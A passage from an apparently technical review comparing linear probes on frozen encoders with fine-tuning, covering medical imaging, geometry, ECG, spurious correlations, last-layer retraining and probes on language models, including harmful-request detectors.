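Encoders have since become far larger, and their pretraining data far more varied. Probes on them do well on ordinary photographs but less consistently on medical images. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) finds that the model's features work well for CT scans but less well in more specialised areas, where it recommends light fine-tuning instead of linear probing alone. A survey, *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), notes that outlining fine details of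 tumours or detecting rare diseases often requires partial or full fine-tuning. It also warns that high probe scores on carefully selected benchmarks can hide weaknesses that appear in clinics.

Geometry allows a cleaner test, because researchers can generate as many labelled drawings as they need. In *NoReGeo*, Abdullaeva, Vasiliuk and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on CLIP embeddings to answer eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether two lines are parallel. They used 10,000 training images per question, in two drawing styles, one showing the complete figure and the other only its labelled points.

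| Training drawings | Test drawings | Frozen CLIP (%) | Fine-tuned CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete figures | Complete figures | 92.6 | 97.4 |
| Points only | Points only | 72.9 | 83.9 |
| Complete figures | Points only | 61.4 | 58.6 |
| Points only | Complete figures | 49.2 | 56.6 |

With this many labels, a shortage of examples cannot explain why the frozen probe fell 11 points behind on drawings of points. The embedding must lack part of the information or hold it in a form that a linear probe cannot use. Even on complete figures, the frozen probe reached only 68% on perpendicular segments, compared with 93% after fine-tuning. Abdullaeva and colleagues conclude that a probe on a frozen encoder solves the tasks almost perfectly, but their results support this only for some questions about complete figures.

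When the drawing style changed between training and testing, the accuracy of both classifiers fell close to 50%, the accuracy of guessing. For example, the frozen probe trained on complete figures to tell whether a segment is a circle's diameter fell from 100% to 54% on bare points. The question about parallel lines was an exception, with 80% accuracy on bare points.

Frozen encoders do better at measuring poses in photographs. Shkolnikov (2026) fitted linear probes to 6,400 images of hands to predict how far each finger bends. The best encoder, SigLIP 2, had an average error of 6.1° and explained 56% of the variance, while encoders trained only on ImageNet labels explained about 40%. A label such as "glove" does not depend on how the fingers bend, so training on class labels does little to make a network keep that information. However, the better encoders also had more pretraining data,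 so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels.

Shkolnikov's tests on head pose show that information can also be lost between the network's output and the probe. A vision transformer produces one vector per image patch, and users often average them into a single embedding. A probe on averaged DINOv2 vectors explained only 5% of the variance in sideways head tilt, compared with 78% when a small trained module weighted the patches by relevance. The patches showing the face carried the information, and averaging them with the background diluted it.

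*TransECG-SSL* (Ayyub, Haider and colleagues, 2026) pretrained a small transformer without labels on one database of heart recordings, froze it, and fitted a linear probe on another to classify heartbeats. The probe was trained on tens of thousands of labelled beats, so this is not a few-shot test, but no patient appeared in both its training and test data. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) of 20% on the first two databases and 33% on the third.

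| Balanced accuracy (%) on the target database | MIT-BIH | INCART | SVDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder pretrained on the same database, frozen | 58.2 | 38.3 | 64.6 |
| Encoder pretrained on another database, frozen | 55.1 | 36.7 | 55.6 to 58.9 |
| Random weights, frozen | 48.2 | 28.1 | 38.8 |
| Whole network trained on target labels from scratch | 55.0 | 36.1 | 55.1 |

Changing the database lowered results by 2 to 9 points, but the frozen encoder still did at least as well as a network trained entirely on the target database. The type of pretraining mattered more. Pretraining with only a contrastive loss, using added noise and changes in signal strength as augmentations, gave results of 20% to 35%, close to chance. Reconstructing hidden parts of the signal did much better, with or without a contrastive term. Ordinary accuracy can mislead in these tests. The encoder moved from MIT-BIH to INCART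 classified 87.4% of beats correctly, but calling every beat normal would have scored 88.6%.

Results from different specialist fields are hard to compare because some studies train more than a linear classifier on the frozen encoder. *DinoDental* (2026), which tests DINOv3 on dental images, uses a linear classifier for classification but trains several extra layers for other tasks. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) trains a nonlinear classifier with 2.1 million parameters on frozen 4,096-dimensional embeddings, so its scores are not evidence that the embeddings are linearly separable.

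Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet may also be a poor guide to which encoder suits a specialist field. *Manekko* (2026) trains encoders for 3D medical scans to imitate encoders trained on ordinary photographs. How well the original encoder captured scene layout predicted the new encoder's quality better than the original's ImageNet probe accuracy did.

### Misleading cues and last-layer retraining

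In the bird example, the embedding was good and the problem lay in the labelled examples. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports that the same is often true of real networks. Its main dataset, Waterbirds, combines cut-out birds with land or water backgrounds. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images (5%) are mismatched, showing a landbird on water or a waterbird on land. The researchers trained ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 networks on versions of the dataset with different shares of mismatched images. They report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the network handles worst.

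| Share of training birds in matching surroundings | Worst-group accuracy, normal test images (%) | Worst-group accuracy, birds on plain grey (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

A network trained only on images of birds in their usual surroundings misclassified most birds in unusual surroundings. When the background was removed, it classified them almost as well as a network trained on balanced data. The first network had learned to encode the bird, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

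This suggests a fix that takes little compute. Kirichenko and colleagues froze the network except for the last layer, which they replaced with a penalised logistic regression fitted to held-out data in which each group was equally common. They repeated the fit on ten random balanced samples and averaged the weights. The held-out data needs labels for both the class and the misleading cue, but the training data needs no cue labels. The table compares this method with Group DRO, which trains the whole network with extra weight on the groups that have the highest loss and needs group labels for the entire training set.

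| Dataset and task | Misleading cue | Ordinary training, worst group (%) | New last layer, worst group (%) | Group DRO, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA: blond hair | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI: relation between two sentences | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments: toxic comments | Mentions of identity groups | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

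Retraining one layer did about as well as retraining the whole network, except on MultiNLI, where it was three points worse. But average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 4.9 points, because the background usually helps to identify a bird.

A few-shot user without a balanced sample faces the same problem. If 95% of birds appear in their usual surroundings, then ten randomly chosen photographs will all show birds in their usual surroundings about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). In those cases, the labels don't show whether a classifier should rely on the bird or the background. Choosing labelled images with varied backgrounds in each class can then help more than using a better classifier.

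Retraining the last layer works only if the embedding still contains the true feature. Kirichenko and colleagues found a case where retraining fails. They built images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit always predicted the label during training, a probe could not distinguish cars from trucks well. When the digit was wrong in 1% of the training images, the probe distinguished them with high accuracy. When the bottom half instead showed easier images, either other digits or items of clothing, the probe succeeded even if the top digit always predicted the label.

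Retraining only the last layer also had limited effect on ImageNet networks, which tend to classify images by texture when texture and shape conflict. A standard ResNet-50 classified 21.4% of such images by shape. Retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%.

Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, object that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They fit the new classifier to useful features selected from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. This agrees with the tunnel effect, in which the layers nearest the loss lose directions needed to separate other classes.

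*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) maps where in an image individual embedding coordinates respond, which worst-group accuracy alone cannot reveal. If the same coordinates respond to both bird and background, new last-layer weights may not be able to separate the two.

Later work has made the method easier to use. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, Qiu and others (2023) reduced the need for group labels by using randomly held-out training examples instead of a group-balanced sample, and giving more weight to those on which the original network had a high loss. Izmailov and others (2022) found that embeddings from ordinary training were about as good for this purpose as those from specialised methods such as Group DRO.

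### Fine-tuning can damage an embedding

Fine-tuning did better in the comparisons on Meta-Dataset, where the test images came from the same collections as the labelled ones. The ranking can reverse when the test images differ from the labelled ones. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) explain why with a two-layer linear network in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*.

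The smallest version has two inputs and a one-dimensional embedding, z = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, which the last layer multiplies by a weight v. Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂ and pretraining has already found the perfect embedding, b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the model only has to learn v = 1. But all the new training examples have x₂ = 0.

1. A linear probe keeps b₁ and b₂ fixed and finds v = 1. Its predictions are then correct for every input, including those with x₂ ≠ 0.
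2. Fine-tuning changes v, b₁ and b₂ together. The gradient for b₂ is proportional to x₂, which is always zero in training, so b₂ stays at 1.
3. Training stops when vb₁ = 1, because the network then fits every example. Many pairs of v and b₁ satisfy this. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps v² − b₁² constant, so the starting value of v determines which pair it reaches.
4. For a new input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the prediction is vb₂ = v. It is correct only if v happens to end at 1.

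| Starting weight v | Weight v after fine-tuning | b₁ after fine-tuning | Prediction for the new input (correct answer: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1.82 |
| 1, from a linear probe | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first two rows, fine-tuning changed the embedding for inputs like the training examples but not for other inputs. The last layer fits the changed embeddings, so it is wrong for the unchanged ones.

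Kumar and colleagues proved a general result for linear networks with many dimensions. If the pretrained embedding is close to perfect and the new inputs include directions missing from the training data, the probe's error on those inputs becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning. This holds at every step of fine-tuning, so stopping early does not help. On data like the training data, fine-tuning has lower error because real embeddings are never perfect and fine-tuning can correct their errors there.

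One possible remedy, shown in the third row of the table, is to fit a linear probe first and start fine-tuning from its weights. Kumar and colleagues tested all three approaches on six datasets and ten shifted versions of them. The shifts included those from sketches to photographs, from satellite images of North America to images of Africa and Europe, and from ordinary ImageNet photographs to drawings and sculptures of the same objects.

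| Average accuracy (%) | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The probe beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The two exceptions, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, are close copies of the original datasets. The probe led by seven points on average, but most of that gap comes from three shifts. On the sketch-to-photograph shift the probe scored 79.7% and fine-tuning 55.5%, and on two difficult ImageNet variants the gaps were about 18 points. Over the other seven shifts the probe led by only 1.2 points on average. Fine-tuning after probing matched or beat plain fine-tuning on all ten.

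The training sets ranged from 20,000 images to over a million, so the probe did not do better merely because fine-tuning overfitted to a handful of examples. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the probe.

They also measured how far fine-tuning moved the embeddings for a dataset of animal photographs. The embeddings of familiar images moved by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167, a small difference in the predicted direction. Probing first had a much clearer effect, making the embeddings move about 20 times less.

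The theory assumes good pretrained features. When the features are weak, fine-tuning can outperform a frozen probe even under shift, as Kumar and colleagues observed when they replaced MoCo-v2 with its weaker predecessor. On the geometry drawings, the frozen probe did slightly better than the fine-tuned network when both were trained on complete figures and tested on points, but the fine-tuned network did better when both were trained on points and tested on complete figures.

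More recent work often changes the network only a little. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) trains DINOv3 to find the altered regions of doctored photographs. After training on a small dataset, full fine-tuning of the largest model had an average F1 score of 0.681 across five separate test benchmarks. Low-rank fine-tuning with LoRA reached 0.774, and the best earlier method 0.530. Full fine-tuning of the two smaller models was unstable and scored only 0.221 and 0.110.

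### Linear probes on language models

Probes on language models face both kinds of failure, and prompting, where the user asks the model for the answer, is an alternative to them. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) compared the two without any labelled texts. The probe's direction for a class such as France was the model's internal activations for the word "France" minus the average over all classes. The probe assigned phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower" to the class with the best-matching direction. A second version trained a small linear map, using only the class names, to push the directions apart. The prompting baseline chose the class name the model gave the highest probability.

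Averaged over their eight tasks, which have four to six classes each, the accuracies are as follows.

| Model | Prompting (%) | Direction from the class name (%) | The same after the linear map (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 73.7 | 70.7 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.1 | 65.5 | 69.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.4 | 67.9 | 72.1 |
| GPT-2 Small | 27.9 | 34.0 | 42.3 |

The averages hide large differences between tasks. For Llama 3 8B, prompting was better at sorting animals (99.7% against 84.2% for the plain directions) and emotions (68.4% against 52.4%), while the directions were better at recognising cartoon characters from their phrases (54.5% against 42.0%). The comparison also favours the directions, because Saurez and colleagues report the best of the model's many attention heads, and selecting the best of so many inflates the score. They left out ordinary supervised probes because these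 tended to overfit on tasks with only 39 to 60 texts per class.

Shkolnikov's hand measurements show a larger gap in accuracy between a probe on a model's activations and the model's own answers. With three worked examples in the prompt, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-3B estimated finger angles with an average error of 20.0°, while a linear probe on its activations had an error of 7.3°. But the probe used 6,400 labelled images, so the result does not show that a probe would be more accurate with only three. Light fine-tuning on 2,000 images reduced the error of the model's own answers to 7.5°, close to the probe's. Neither Saurez and colleagues nor Shkolnikov gave the probe and the prompt the same labelled examples, which a fair few-shot comparison would require.

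*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) is the widest test of how probes perform with few labels. It tests whether sparse autoencoders make probes on the last-token activations of Gemma 2 9B more reliable, across 113 yes-or-no text tasks with between 2 and 1,024 training examples. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few directions out of many thousands, and researchers can often interpret those directions. Sparse autoencoders gave no meaningful average improvement at any number of examples, although they might be expected to help most when labels are scarce, by letting a probe ignore directions unrelated to the task.

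Kantamneni and colleagues also trained probes on eight ordinary tasks and tested them on 300 altered examples of each. Three tests changed the language, three altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two used harder versions of grammar and logic tasks. Logistic regression on the raw activations often performed better on the altered examples than the probes built on sparse autoencoders.

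In one of these tests, a sparse probe relied partly on an irrelevant direction. The probe was trained to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and tested in another language. One of its eight directions responded to "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". Keeping only the direction most relevant to living rooms raised the AUC on the shifted test by 0.024, and the same pruning raised it by 0.052 on a logic task.

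Simpler probes may be more reliable under distribution shift. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) moves probes from one language model to another and finds that a probe using only the difference between two class averages matches or beats tuned logistic regression. It also cites an earlier observation by Marks and Tegmark that such probes generalize better to unfamiliar data within a single model. The nearest-centre rule also separates two classes along the difference between their averages.

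A plausible reason is that logistic regression can give a large weight to a small but very consistent cue. Suppose the true feature separates two classes by 2 units with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an incidental feature of the training texts, such as their punctuation, separates them by 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the two features vary independently and normally within each class, logistic regression with plenty of data and no penalty weights each feature by its separation divided by its variance, which is 8 for the true feature and 500 for the punctuation. The difference of averages gives them weights of 2 and 0.2. If the punctuation habits reverse in new texts, logistic regression misclassifies almost all of them, while the difference-of-averages classifier performs about as well as before. In the bird example the misleading cue was large, so using the difference of averages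 did not help.

The score of a probe that detects harmful requests can depend on the test set. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained such probes on four base models with XSTest, a set of prompts whose safe examples deliberately contain alarming words. On XSTest, the probes beat a classifier that used only the prompt's text by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC. On OR-Bench, their advantage was 0.03 to 0.20 AUC, and they flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but were not. The probes had partly learned to detect alarming language instead of harm.

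A change of format can cause similar problems even when the topic stays the same. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on a language model's activations perform poorly on very long inputs and multi-turn conversations. It adds that these conditions also make the language models less reliable, so the poor performance may come partly from the activations rather than the probes.
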